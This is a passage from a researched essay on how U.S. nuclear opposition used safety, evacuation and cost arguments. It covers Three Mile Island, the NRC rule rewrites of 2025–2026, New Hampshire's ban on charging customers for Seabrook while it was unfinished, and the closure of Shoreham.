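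The people who had noticed the actual fault were insiders. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the company did not pass the warning to its customers before the accident. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, had also been pressing the agency about Davis-Besse and took his worries to two commissioners a few days before Three Mile Island.

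The accident seems to deserve most of the credit for the timing and strength of the reforms. The movement had already raised the issue of evacuation, and it helped make the accident politically hard to dismiss. Roughly 65,000 people or more marched in Washington that May. But the United States had no case with only a large accident or only an organized movement to compare this one with. Cost mattered mainly afterwards, when the new requirements made reactors more expensive.

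### What has happened since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which directed the NRC to rewrite all its regulations by late November 2026. Under the order, the NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on license extensions within a year. The order also required the agency to cut staff, simplify public hearings and reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. It directed the NRC to reconsider the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", because Trump rejected the underlying theory that any dose carries some risk.

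The NRC has missed the deadline for the full rewrite. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*), but the agency finished several rules that autumn. The first major change to its reactor regulations lets applicants use test data from Energy Department and military demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*). Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements.

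The new hearing rule matters more to intervenors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) gives a target of about a year for most cases. Hearings will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC admits an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish reviewing the design. This saves months, but an intervenor may have to prepare its case before the staff's analysis is complete.

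In November the NRC issued a rule that limits the advisory committee to safety-significant matters, such as reactor types that are "truly novel or noteworthy", a phrase from Trump's order (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The Kemeny Commission had also said in 1979 that the committee need not review every application. But it wanted the committee to have more staff and the right to intervene in hearings, whereas Trump ordered the NRC to shrink the committee.

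By that autumn the emergency-planning rule had not changed for large reactors, although a 2023 rule already let developers of small reactors propose smaller zones. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed going much further.

| | Current rule for large reactors | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Zone for prompt shelter or evacuation | About 10 miles | Generally 2 to 10 miles, or only the plant site for reactors under 300 megawatts of heat |
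| Zone for food and water | About 50 miles | No fixed zone, though plans must still cover contaminated food and water |
| State and local plans | The applicant submits them to the NRC | The applicant consults the governments and describes the contact |
| Evacuation-time estimates | Updated after each census, and between censuses if the population changes enough | Updated after each census |

A reactor that produces 300 megawatts of heat generates roughly 100 megawatts of electricity, so the small reactors planned in Washington State would probably fall below the limit. A county next to such a plant would have no evacuation plan to withhold. Counties next to existing large plants would keep some influence, because the operator would need state and local governments to agree before asking the NRC for a smaller zone.

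To support smaller zones, the NRC cites decades of studies suggesting that the 1978 analysis was too cautious. International standards recommend a precautionary zone of only about two to three miles for large reactors, and the Kemeny Commission preferred to base plans on the likely doses from different kinds of accident rather than on a fixed distance. But with smaller zones, communities beyond the boundary would be less prepared and less practiced if a release were larger than the studies predict. The NRC answers that a response can expand during an emergency. At Three Mile Island, though, the surrounding counties had evacuation plans for only a five-mile radius, and officials had to improvise plans for 10 and 20 miles during the accident.

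The NRC also proposed removing the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle while keeping its numerical dose limits (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). The principle had been part of American radiation protection for 50 years (ABC News, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026). Another proposal, in September, would allow more flexibility in staffing control rooms and change what plants must report about minor events (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The accident had exposed weaknesses in both areas, among others.

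Even some supporters of nuclear power want limits on the rewrite of the NRC's rules. In its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance praises much of the rewrite but asks for "guardrails" and for the NRC to publish its commissioners' votes.

The official reasons for these changes included demand for electricity, partly from AI. Trump's order names AI as an energy-intensive industry that nuclear power could supply, and sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In proposing the July rules, Nieh said the regulations had not kept pace with "new technologies and our energy needs" (quoted in Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Murphy's report for Reuters lists data centers, electric vehicles and crypto mining as sources of the growing demand.

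AI probably did not start the change. NRC staff were working on more flexible emergency planning in 2006, the rule for small reactors dates from 2023, and Congress told the agency in 2024 to license reactors more efficiently. Rising demand strengthened the argument for these efforts and gave them a deadline. Electricity bills played little part in the official case. Trump's order does not mention them, and the $1.86 billion the NRC expects its July proposal to save would go to the agency and the industry.

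## Seabrook: a ban on charging customers for an unfinished plant

Opponents of the Seabrook plant, on the New Hampshire coast, spent two decades making all three arguments against it. They used the cost argument to win a state law in 1979 that helped to bankrupt the plant's main owner, but one of the two planned reactors opened anyway.

### Town votes and occupations

Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), the state's largest utility, first wanted to build a nuclear plant near Portsmouth. The AEC rejected that site because a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs from the nearby air base might crash into the plant. In 1972 the company turned to Seabrook, a fishing town of about 5,000 people, and proposed two reactors of 1,150 megawatts each. According to *Seabrook* (Bupp, 1985), a history of the project's finances, a town meeting approved the plan unanimously. PSNH expected the pair to cost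 about $900 million and planned to own half.

Local opinion soon changed. Residents worried about tourism and an earthquake fault, but the objection that caused PSNH the most trouble was about warm water. The plant would draw in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day and return it about 40 degrees warmer. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, a local group formed in 1969 to oppose the plant, said this would harm shellfish. Between 1975 and 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the cooling tunnels, rejected them, approved them again, lost in court and approved them a third time. The NRC withdrew the construction permit whenever the approval lapsed. According to Bupp, this paralyzed the project for three years, during which the cost estimate reached about $2 billion and critics turned to the cost. The warm-water objection failed to stop the plant but strengthened the cost argument.

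In early 1976 Seabrook and several neighboring towns voted at their annual meetings to reject the plant. The votes did not bind PSNH or the state, and the project went ahead. An NRC licensing board approved the construction permit that June, and three weeks later opponents founded the Clamshell Alliance to occupy the site. The alliance opposed all nuclear plants. It trained its members in nonviolence, made decisions by consensus and told the police its plans in advance.

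The Clamshell Alliance tried to multiply its numbers by ten with each action. On August 1, 1976, police arrested 18 New Hampshire residents on the site, and three weeks later they arrested about 180 people from around New England. On April 30, 1977, about 1,800 people walked onto the site and pitched tents, and police arrested the 1,415 who stayed. More than 500 were still in National Guard armories 13 days later, when the state released everyone without bail. The alliance's own history, *Taking Direct Action*, credits the publicity with inspiring similar groups across the country, including the Abalone Alliance in California.

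The next occupation, planned for June 1978, divided the alliance. PSNH had put up tall fences. Some members wanted to cut them, while others thought this would break the rule against damaging property and drive away local supporters. The state attorney general, Tom Rath, knew about the dispute and how slowly the group reached decisions, and a few weeks beforehand he offered to allow a legal rally on the site instead. Nearby residents who had lent land for campsites began to withdraw, fearing violence. The alliance's coordinating committee accepted the offer without seeking consensus. About 20,000 people came to the rally, but the decision damaged members' trust in the alliance, which never regained the numbers or credibility it had in 1977. Some of those who had wanted an occupation formed a new group. In October 1979 about 2,000 people pulled down fences at the site, and police drove them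 off with tear gas, batons and fire hoses.

The occupations interrupted work only briefly. They made Seabrook nationally known, and some of the organizers then turned to the company's finances.

### The election of 1978

In May 1978 the state's Public Utilities Commission let PSNH earn a return on $111 million of construction work in progress (CWIP) at Seabrook and a few other plants. The commission had previously kept such spending out of the rate base, according to the state supreme court's opinion in *In re Public Service Co* (Batchelder, 1988). Bupp dates the decision to 1977 and puts the rate increase at 20 percent, half of it for Seabrook. The legislature passed a ban on such charges, but Governor Meldrim Thomson, a Republican and an enthusiastic supporter of the plant, vetoed it.

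Jeff Brummer, a founder of the Clamshell Alliance, worked to make the charges the chief issue in that year's election for governor. The Democratic candidate, a car dealer named Hugh Gallen, took up the cause, and bumper stickers read "Whip CWIP — Vote Gallen". Gallen won by 133,133 votes to 122,464, or 49 percent to 45, according to the certified figures in the New Hampshire Department of State's *Manual for the General Court* (1979).

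In *The Anti-CWIP Law at 40*, Donald Kreis, the state's consumer advocate, called the charges the issue that "catapulted" Gallen to victory. The National Governors Association's *Gov. Hugh J. Gallen* instead attributes his win to a split among Republicans. Wesley Powell, a former governor who had lost the Republican primary to Thomson, ran as an independent and took 12,349 votes, more than Gallen's margin of 10,669.

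The split is a weak explanation by itself. If all of Powell's voters had chosen between the other two candidates, Thomson would have needed more than 93 percent of them to win. Some may also have left Thomson because of their electricity bills, in which case the two explanations overlap. Republicans in general did not have a bad year, since Gordon Humphrey won 11,000 more votes than Thomson on the same ballot and took a U.S. Senate seat from a Democrat. Thomson had won 58 percent two years earlier. Something about Thomson in particular drove voters away, and the charges are the obvious candidate, since he had vetoed the ban and his opponent campaigned on it. But neither Kreis nor the governors' association cites a poll that asked voters for their reasons, and a governor seeking a fourth term can lose support over many other things.

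Gallen signed the ban on May 7, 1979. In three increasingly detailed sentences, it forbids any charge based on the cost of unfinished construction. Senators had proposed two amendments to protect PSNH's finances, including one that would have let the commission make exceptions, but both failed. Legislators accepted that customers would pay more in the end if the plant succeeded, so that investors would bear the loss if it failed.

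The new governor opposed the charges but not the plant. In 1979 he called out the National Guard to protect Seabrook from demonstrators, and the National Governors Association credits this for his reelection over Thomson the following year. In 1981 he supported a bill for $500 million in bonds for PSNH, which electricity customers would have repaid. The House defeated it 168 to 167. The Clamshell Alliance wanted construction to end, but neither the law it helped to win nor the program of the governor it helped to elect included this demand. This is dilution in the sense used here, though there is little sign that a campaign in New Hampshire against nuclear power as such would have won either the law or the election.

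### How the ban affected the company

PSNH could no longer afford its half of Seabrook. In March 1979, when the ban was clearly coming, it announced that it would sell part of its share. The Three Mile Island accident happened the same month, and buyers lost interest. The largest, a consortium of Massachusetts town utilities, cut its planned purchase from 14 percent of the plant to at most 6. The Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes' Achilles Heel* credits members who lived in those towns and fought the purchase at town meetings and before local electricity boards. The accident probably helped them. The state commission also required PSNH to keep at least 28 percent of the plant. A consumer council created by the legislature contested the reduction in PSNH's share before the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *Appeal of Legislative Utility Consumers' Council* (1980). PSNH still owned almost 36 percent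 at the end.

PSNH therefore had to borrow. In 1980 it reported a profit of $60 million, but this included $72 million of accumulating return on unfinished plants, none of it cash. It spent $233 million on construction that year and paid $48 million in dividends. Investors and lenders supplied $200 million of this total, and most of the rest came from running down its working capital. By January 1982 rating agencies had rated its bonds below investment grade. The table compares the estimates in Bupp and the press with the state commission's record of what PSNH had invested in the first reactor.

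| | Estimated cost of the plant | PSNH's investment in the first reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1977 | about $2 billion | $65 million |
| Spring 1979, when the ban passed | $2.6 billion | $214 million |
| End of 1981 | $3.6 billion | $446 million |
| End of 1982 | $5.25 billion | $607 million |
| 1984 | $6.9 billion (PSNH) or $10.1 billion (its engineering firm) | $1.08 billion |
| End of 1987 | $5.4 billion, for one reactor | $1.77 billion |

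The second reactor was less than a quarter built when PSNH halted it in September 1983. Connecticut's regulators had just ordered the plant's two Connecticut owners to stop paying for it, and owners of 59 percent of the plant later voted to cancel the reactor. In April 1984 PSNH stopped work on the first reactor as well. Work resumed about three months later, when New Hampshire's supreme court let PSNH borrow $425 million.

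PSNH finished the first reactor in October 1986 but had no license to run it, and while it waited the project's cost grew by about $50 million a month. In August 1987 it asked for an emergency rate increase of 15 percent. The commission agreed that the company needed the money but found no lawful way to provide it. Raising the rate base or the allowance for expenses would have charged customers for Seabrook. Raising the return would have meant allowing shareholders a 52 percent return, which the commission saw as a way around the ban. In October the company said it would miss $37.5 million in bond payments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Seabrook Costs Force N.H. Utility to Default on Bonds*.

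PSNH argued in court that the ban, applied in these circumstances, took its property without compensation. The state supreme court rejected that argument on January 26, 1988. Batchelder wrote that investors are entitled to a return that matches their risk, and that the commission had raised PSNH's return in 1980 because the ban had made its shares riskier. Investors had already been compensated for the risk, so they could not shift it to customers after the loss came. "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout," Batchelder wrote. Two days later PSNH filed for bankruptcy, the first major private utility to do so since the Great Depression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount*. The company attributed the filing to the size of its investment in Seabrook, the delay in licensing and the ban.

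New Hampshire's ban was stricter than Missouri's, which left room for a utility to recover its spending on a cancelled plant. In 1984 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a utility could not charge customers for a plant that never entered service, even through a higher return meant to make up the loss. David Souter, later a U.S. Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. Safety, conservation and ratepayer groups all took part in the case.

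That reading protected customers, but it also gave PSNH a strong reason to finish the first reactor. Once the company had put a billion dollars into it, PSNH would lose all the money if it cancelled and could start charging customers only if the reactor opened. Bupp thought in 1985 that customers would be better off without the plant and that PSNH might not survive cancelling it unless customers paid a substantial part of its losses. Opponents would have found it easier to stop the reactor if PSNH could have afforded to cancel it.

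### Turning the cost victory into a safety case

The NRC required applicants to show that they could pay for their plants, because a company short of money might neglect safety. The agency had found PSNH financially qualified in January 1978, and opponents saw that the ban undermined this finding. In March 1979, before Gallen had signed the law, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League asked the agency to reconsider. That summer the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, a regional group, backed the League with its *Memorandum in Support of Seacoast Anti-Pollution League Requests* (1979).

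The memorandum combined the cost and safety arguments in one legal request. It asked the NRC to suspend the construction permits until the agency had decided whether the owners could still pay for the plant, analyzed an accident worse than the plant was designed for, and determined that people within 30 miles could evacuate. On the owners' finances, it noted that the NRC had approved PSNH's finances while charging customers for the unfinished plant was still possible, and that by June 1979 a bank had refused the company a loan and an investor had broken off talks. On the accident analysis, it quoted NRC staff during the Three Mile Island accident, one of whom called the damage to the core "just unbelievable". Construction continued. The 1980 emergency-planning rule later met part of the evacuation demand by setting a 10-mile zone.

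In September 1984 the NRC made the financial argument much harder to use by exempting regulated utilities from having to prove their financial qualifications before receiving an operating license. It assumed that state commissions would always let utilities collect enough to run a reactor safely. That was a fair assumption in most states, but New Hampshire law barred PSNH from collecting anything for a plant until it served customers.

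Opponents now had to ask the NRC for a waiver. In July 1987 the neighboring town of Hampton and two citizen groups, the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution and the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, filed their *Intervenors' Petition to Waive Regulations 50.33(f) and 50.57(4)*. PSNH wanted to test the reactor at low power before it had permission for full operation. Even a short test would make the reactor radioactive, and if the NRC then refused a full license, somebody would have to dismantle it and dispose of the fuel, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Under state law the owners could not charge customers for any of this unless the plant went into service. PSNH had told investors that it would have difficulty avoiding bankruptcy. The NRC had said in 1984 that it might make an exception where a state commission would not let a utility recover its full operating costs, and the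 petitioners argued that this was such a case.

The petition did not keep the reactor from opening, but it was a rare attempt to use a rule about customers' bills as grounds for a safety objection. It pointed to a real gap, since the NRC's exemption relied on state regulators whom New Hampshire's legislature had forbidden to help. The argument was also awkward for some of the plant's opponents, who had worked to cut off the company's income and now argued that it was too poor to be trusted with a reactor. If a lack of money does make a utility less safe, the ban had increased the danger as well as exposing it.

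### Evacuation, and the opening of one reactor

The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League raised environmental objections in the 1970s and turned to emergency planning in the early 1980s, according to the University of New Hampshire Library's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League Papers*. It had a powerful ally in Massachusetts, whose border is two miles from the plant. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for the six Massachusetts communities within 10 miles of Seabrook, saying no plan could work. In 1987, FEMA objected to New Hampshire's plans because it doubted they would protect summer beach crowds.

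Because of the ban, this delay hurt PSNH far more than it would have hurt a company already charging customers for the plant. Each month without a license, PSNH owed more interest and had no income from Seabrook. The combination of the ban and the evacuation dispute pushed PSNH into bankruptcy.

After the bankruptcy, PSNH kept operating under court protection and seeking a license for the reactor, and new owners later took over the project. The NRC's 1987 rule and President Reagan's 1988 order let a utility's own emergency plan replace the one Massachusetts would not write. The first reactor began commercial operation in August 1990, 11 years late, at a cost of $6.2 billion. It still operates, and in March 2026 New England's governors called for it to keep running. The owners scrapped the second reactor after spending about $900 million on it.

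### Campaigners or managers

The Clamshell Alliance presents Seabrook's financial collapse as a victory. It says the ban began the crisis, and the lost share sales and the one-vote defeat of the bond bill deepened it until the money ran out in 1984. Bupp blames mismanagement by PSNH and its regulators. He says the regulators wasted three years on the cooling tunnels, and that PSNH then risked its existence to finish the plant when it could have abandoned it in 1980 at a painful but survivable loss.

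The investment figures support much of Bupp's case. PSNH made about seven-eighths of its investment in the first reactor after the ban had passed, when its managers knew that customers would pay nothing for the plant until it ran. Utilities elsewhere were abandoning half-built reactors in the same years. Other owners of Seabrook were also in trouble, though not because of New Hampshire's law. United Illuminating, a Connecticut company that owned 20 percent of the plant, was trying to sell half its share in 1979, and its bonds had also fallen below investment grade by early 1982. High interest rates and the design changes required after Three Mile Island raised costs for every owner. PSNH cited the design changes when it raised its cost estimate from $2.6 billion to $3.2 billion in 1980.

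But the campaigners had changed the terms of management's bet. If PSNH had been allowed to charge customers during construction, it would have had income from Seabrook throughout the 1980s, and might have finished the first reactor without bankruptcy and gone further with the second. Customers would then have financed much more of the plant in advance, including the second reactor, which never ran. The campaign's clearest achievement was making investors, rather than customers, take the first loss. Its part in the cancellation of the second reactor is harder to judge, because rising costs, Connecticut's regulators and the other owners' wish to get out also contributed.

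Customers still paid a good deal, because the ban only postponed charges for the first reactor until it was running. Years later, the Clamshell Alliance complained that customers were still paying off nuclear debt through a "transition charge" on their electricity bills. Customers also paid the higher return that compensated investors for the ban. By 2019, though, Seabrook was producing some of the cheapest power in New England, according to Kreis, who admires the ban.

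### The law in 2026

The ban appears to be still in force. Kreis described it as current law at its fortieth anniversary, and judging by the New Hampshire Bulletin's *Nuclear power dominated energy debate in Concord* (2026), none of the nuclear bills that legislators debated in 2026 would have repealed it. It qualifies as a safeguard, and it held under severe pressure in 1988, when the court enforced it against a company two days from bankruptcy.

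The ban has mattered less since then, because in the late 1990s New Hampshire barred its utilities from owning power plants, partly in reaction to Seabrook's overruns, and so they had no new reactors to charge for. In June 2026 legislators sent Governor Kelly Ayotte a bill that would loosen the ownership rule by letting utilities own gas or nuclear units of less than 5 megawatts. No nuclear plant is that small, but Michael Harrington, a Republican legislator who supports nuclear power, opposed the bill as a step back toward "the way it was when Seabrook was in effect". Ayotte had called for more nuclear power that January, but in May she vetoed a bill to let utilities sign contracts with new reactors because she was worried about the cost to ratepayers.

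## Shoreham: evacuation and electricity rates together

Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, was the first American nuclear plant that its owner completed and then abandoned before selling any of its electricity. Opponents argued that it was dangerous, that nobody could evacuate the island, and that customers could not afford the plant. They got the plant closed, but customers still paid for most of it.

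### From $65 million to $5.6 billion

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was a private utility that served Long Island and the Rockaways in Queens. In April 1965 it proposed a reactor costing $65 million to $75 million, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996). Two years later LILCO chose a 540-megawatt design and estimated the cost at $124 million. In 1969 it enlarged the reactor to 820 megawatts and raised the estimate to $217 million. The estimate was $560 million in 1973, when construction began, and about $2 billion by the late 1970s. LILCO put the final cost at $5.6 billion.

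Shoreham cost about 26 times the 1969 estimate for a plant of the size LILCO built. Newspapers reported that it had cost 80 times the original estimate, but that estimate was for a smaller reactor. About $2 billion of the final cost was interest.

LILCO said new federal safety rules caused most of the increase. It also blamed inflation and contractors' refusal to work for fixed prices while the rules kept changing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*, an account sympathetic to the company. In December 1985 New York's Public Service Commission, which set the state's electricity rates, ruled that $1.4 billion of the cost came from mistakes by LILCO's managers and that shareholders would have to bear it.

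### Opposition before and after Three Mile Island

Opponents raised the siting argument from the start. At the construction permit hearings in the early 1970s, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, a local group, challenged the choice of site and argued that LILCO could not plan adequately for an emergency there. The licensing board rejected this, partly because LILCO had already consulted local authorities. The county government supported the plant. In 1970 the Suffolk County executive, H. Lee Dennison, urged the board to license it immediately, arguing that an island had to supply its own power.

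Residents first protested at the site in 1976, and around then Nora Bredes and other local mothers began raising health concerns at county meetings, according to Swarthmore College's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham*. The movement grew much larger after Three Mile Island. In June 1979 more than 15,000 people gathered outside the plant, and police arrested over 600 who climbed the fence. In *Nuclear Waste*, a *Long Island Press* retrospective, Bolger and Twarowski (2009) call it the largest protest in the island's history.

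Bredes later led the Shoreham Opponents Coalition, which intervened in the hearings on the plant's operating license. The coalition and the county argued that LILCO had divided its equipment too simply into safety-related items, which had to meet the strictest standards, and everything else. They argued that a fault in ordinary equipment could disable a safety system, and that LILCO had not studied such combinations systematically. The accident at Three Mile Island had begun with ordinary pumps, which gave the argument some weight. In 1983 the board nevertheless decided most of the technical questions in LILCO's favor. It did not resolve the dispute over the backup diesel generators, which had failed in LILCO's own tests and would have to power the emergency cooling if the plant lost outside electricity.

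The safety argument had therefore led to close examination of LILCO's engineering but had not stopped the plant. The county's refusal to plan for an evacuation kept LILCO from getting a full license.

### The county's refusal

Suffolk County worked with LILCO on emergency planning for about a decade, including after Three Mile Island. The county executive approved a radiation plan in 1978. In December 1979 he signed an agreement to update it, and his successor, Peter Cohalan, had approved the terms before taking office. In September 1981 the county contracted to write a new plan that met the stricter federal rules, and LILCO would pay $245,000 for it.

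In February 1982 the county hired new lawyers for the license hearings, and the next day it told LILCO that taking the company's money looked like a conflict of interest. The county returned the first payment, reassigned the two planners who had nearly finished the work, and paid outside consultants about $600,000 to draft another plan. On February 17, 1983, after hearings, the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident. It ended the county's planning and said that adopting any plan would mislead the public into thinking it was protected. Governor Mario Cuomo, who had taken office that January, told state officials not to approve a plan sponsored by LILCO.

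The county had a reasonable case. Long Island has water on three sides, and the roads off it lead west through New York City. People living east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to escape. Many people farther away would probably have left too, as they did around Three Mile Island, and filled the same roads. Stephen Musolino, a health physicist at nearby Brookhaven National Laboratory who supported the plant, thought this danger was exaggerated. He told Bolger and Twarowski that a release could take days to begin and that people could simply walk two miles away before then.

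The fullest account of the county's change of position comes from its opponent, in a legal brief against the county's motion to end the license proceeding (LILCO, 1983). LILCO argued that the county had made up its mind before the hearings, quoting a legislator's letter that described them as preparation for a lawsuit. It also pointed out that the county's own consultants had never written that planning was impossible. Even by LILCO's account, though, the county was still promising a plan of its own when it broke with the company in 1982, and did not refuse to have any plan until a year later.

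The NRC let the proceeding continue, so LILCO tried to show that it could handle an evacuation without the county. It formed an emergency organization, staffed mostly by its own employees, to run bus routes and direct traffic. New York and the county sued, and a state court held that a private company could not lawfully carry out this plan because directing traffic and ordering evacuations were police powers. NRC licensing boards also ruled against LILCO.

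In a 1984 letter, President Reagan assured William Carney, the local congressman, that his administration did not favor overriding state and local objections to an evacuation plan. Federal agencies nevertheless scheduled an exercise for February 1986 in which their own staff would play the missing county officials. The county responded with an ordinance that made such role-playing a crime. In *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, Roberts (1986), then a White House lawyer and later chief justice of the United States, advised that Reagan's letter did not prevent the government from suing. He reasoned that the county was resisting any plan at all, not objecting to a particular one. A federal judge blocked the ordinance, and the exercise went ahead.

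### Fear and rates

Official documents are poor evidence of officials' motives, because each body gave the reason that matched its powers. A county could decide whether to write an emergency plan and a state could regulate electricity companies, but neither could regulate radiation. The county's resolution mentioned only safety, while the 1986 state law that created a public authority to take over LILCO rested on cost. The law's findings, in the New York State Senate's *Declaration of legislative findings and declarations*, cite excessive electricity prices, businesses seriously considering leaving the area and LILCO's imprudence in building the plant. They mention neither a reactor accident nor evacuation, although the legislature passed the law three months after Chernobyl.

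Polls show that fear of accidents could turn people against a nuclear plant regardless of electricity rates. In June 1976, 45 percent of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a nuclear plant in their area. This rose to 60 percent in April 1979, days after Three Mile Island, and to 73 percent in June 1986, after Chernobyl. Most of those people were not paying for Shoreham, but national polls cannot show how much rates added to the opposition on Long Island. Carney's departure from Congress does not show this either, although *A look back at the Shoreham nuclear plant protest, 40 years later*, in The Suffolk Times, reports that he said he left because he wanted the plant open and his constituents did not.

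The Three Mile Island accident does not explain the timing either, because the county signed its planning contract with LILCO two and a half years later. By 1982 the expected cost had risen again, and the 1980 emergency-planning rule had given the county a way to hold up the plant. Opening the plant would bring its full cost into electricity rates, so blocking the license also put off a large increase in bills. This gave people who were not afraid of radiation a reason to support the county's refusal.

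Once LILCO had finished the plant, the cost argument for closing it became much weaker. The construction money had already been spent, and closing the plant meant paying to dismantle it and buying other fuel. The governor's office answered that closure would bring LILCO a large tax write-off and let it refinance its debt more cheaply. But a state concerned only with rates could have let the plant run and made shareholders bear more of its cost. The state's chief negotiator, Vincent Tese, said safety had been the issue "from day one". He had an interest in saying so, but the decision to tear down a working plant fits that explanation better than a concern about rates.

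Two other plants in New York suggest that neither argument was enough alone to stop a plant. Nine Mile Point 2, on Lake Ontario, cost about $6 billion and was partly owned by LILCO, but its county cooperated with evacuation planning and it opened in 1988. Rockland County stopped cooperating with evacuation planning for Indian Point, which is closer to New York City than Shoreham, in 1982, yet the NRC let the plant's two reactors keep running. They were harder to stop because they were already in service, and customers did not face a multibillion-dollar rate increase because of them.

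### Three settlements

After the NRC narrowed its emergency-planning rule in late 1987, the state could no longer count on the evacuation issue to keep the plant closed, but it still controlled LILCO's income. *Licensed to kill?* (Aron, 1997), a book-length study of the case, has a chapter on this "state economic power". In September 1987 the Public Service Commission had refused LILCO a rate increase, and a nuclear lobbying group took this to mean that LILCO would never get an increase if Shoreham received a license. In the spring of 1988 the new public authority offered three times to buy the company's stock. LILCO's board rejected the offers, but the law also allowed the authority to take the company by eminent domain.

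LILCO and the state reached an agreement in May 1988 and replaced it the following year. In February 1989 LILCO settled a lawsuit in which Suffolk County accused it of lying to the Public Service Commission to get rate increases that kept construction going. A jury had found against the company, but the judge, Jack Weinstein, set the verdict aside, partly because he feared that similar claims from every customer would bankrupt LILCO, according to the South Shore Press' *Long Island Clean Energy Push Continues*.

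| | May 1988 agreement | February 1989 agreement | Racketeering settlement, February 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | The state buys it for $1 and dismantles it | LILCO never operates it and transfers it to the public authority for $1 | Not decided |
| Rates | Up 5% a year for three years, and perhaps for up to seven more | Up 5.4%, then 5% twice, with smaller increases possible for the rest of a ten-year recovery | $390 million in reductions over ten years, plus $10 million for former customers |
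| Other terms | LILCO stays private and pays for the dismantling; a state agency builds replacement plants | LILCO returns to financial health as a private company | A citizens' board to watch LILCO |
| Result | Lapsed without the legislature's approval | Regulators, shareholders and the authority approved it by June 1989 | Took effect |

The Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* and *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* give the terms of the first agreement. After signing the agreement, LILCO kept seeking a full license but promised not to run the reactor above the test level if it got one. The NRC granted the license in April 1989, two months after LILCO had agreed never to use it. By then the NRC had ruled against the opponents on both safety and siting, and the plant was closing because of a deal over electricity rates.

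In the 1989 agreement, the campaign gave up its demand on cost to win its demand on safety. Opponents at Seabrook had done roughly the reverse. They won protection for customers, but one reactor opened. Richard Kessel, who ran New York's Consumer Protection Board, welcomed the 1988 Shoreham terms, saying "Safety comes first", although his job was to represent the people who would pay.

Customers got much less from the racketeering settlement than its $390 million total suggests. Split among more than a million customers, it came to less than $40 a year each, while Shoreham added $424 to the average household's bill in 1994 alone. The settlement also left open whether the plant would operate (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). The customers' lawyer, Judith Vladeck, recommended it on the understanding that Shoreham would close, but other lawyers disagreed about whether it would (Los Angeles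 Times, *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit*).

### What customers paid

LILCO's shareholders bore the $1.4 billion that the Public Service Commission had disallowed, about a quarter of the cost, and received no dividends for five years. The company could deduct part of the loss from its taxes. Customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years for a plant that had never supplied them. Missouri's regulators had put the whole cost of the cancelled Callaway II on shareholders, and New Hampshire's law would have forbidden any charge for a plant that never opened. New York had no such law, and it needed LILCO to recover so that the company could keep supplying electricity.

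The Public Service Commission approved six rate increases between February 1989 and December 1993. Together they raised rates by 31 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 20 percent. In the summer of 1994 LILCO's customers paid 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest price in the country and almost twice the national average.

Dismantling the reactor cost $181.5 million, and the public authority finished on time and within budget. Closing, owning and decommissioning Shoreham cost about $965 million in total, including $418 million in taxes and similar payments that an operating plant would also have owed. LILCO passed these costs on to its customers. A state law, Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 1005-A*, had made the utility responsible for them, but it protected only the customers of the New York Power Authority, the state agency that helped do the work.

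LILCO had also tested the reactor at low power in 1985, before the company had an approved evacuation plan. The testing contaminated the reactor, which made the closure more expensive. LILCO's managers believed that a full license was likely and that waiting would cost more.

### What remained

The main institution that came out of the campaign was the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which the legislature created in 1986 to close Shoreham, find another use for the site, encourage conservation and take over LILCO if that would lower rates. Ten years later, state auditors found that LIPA had dismantled the plant but had neither lowered electricity costs nor found a use for the site. They suggested giving its work on behalf of ratepayers to another agency.

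LIPA bought LILCO's grid in 1998 and took on much of the Shoreham debt. In 2009 about 16 percent of a customer's bill still went toward LIPA's $7 billion debt, half of it from Shoreham. In 2023 a commission that the state legislature had set up to study LIPA's future found in its *Final Report on the Establishment of a Public Power Model* that LIPA's rates were among the highest in the nation and that its customers were less satisfied than those of almost any other large public utility. The commission blamed LIPA's unusual practice of hiring a private company to run the grid.

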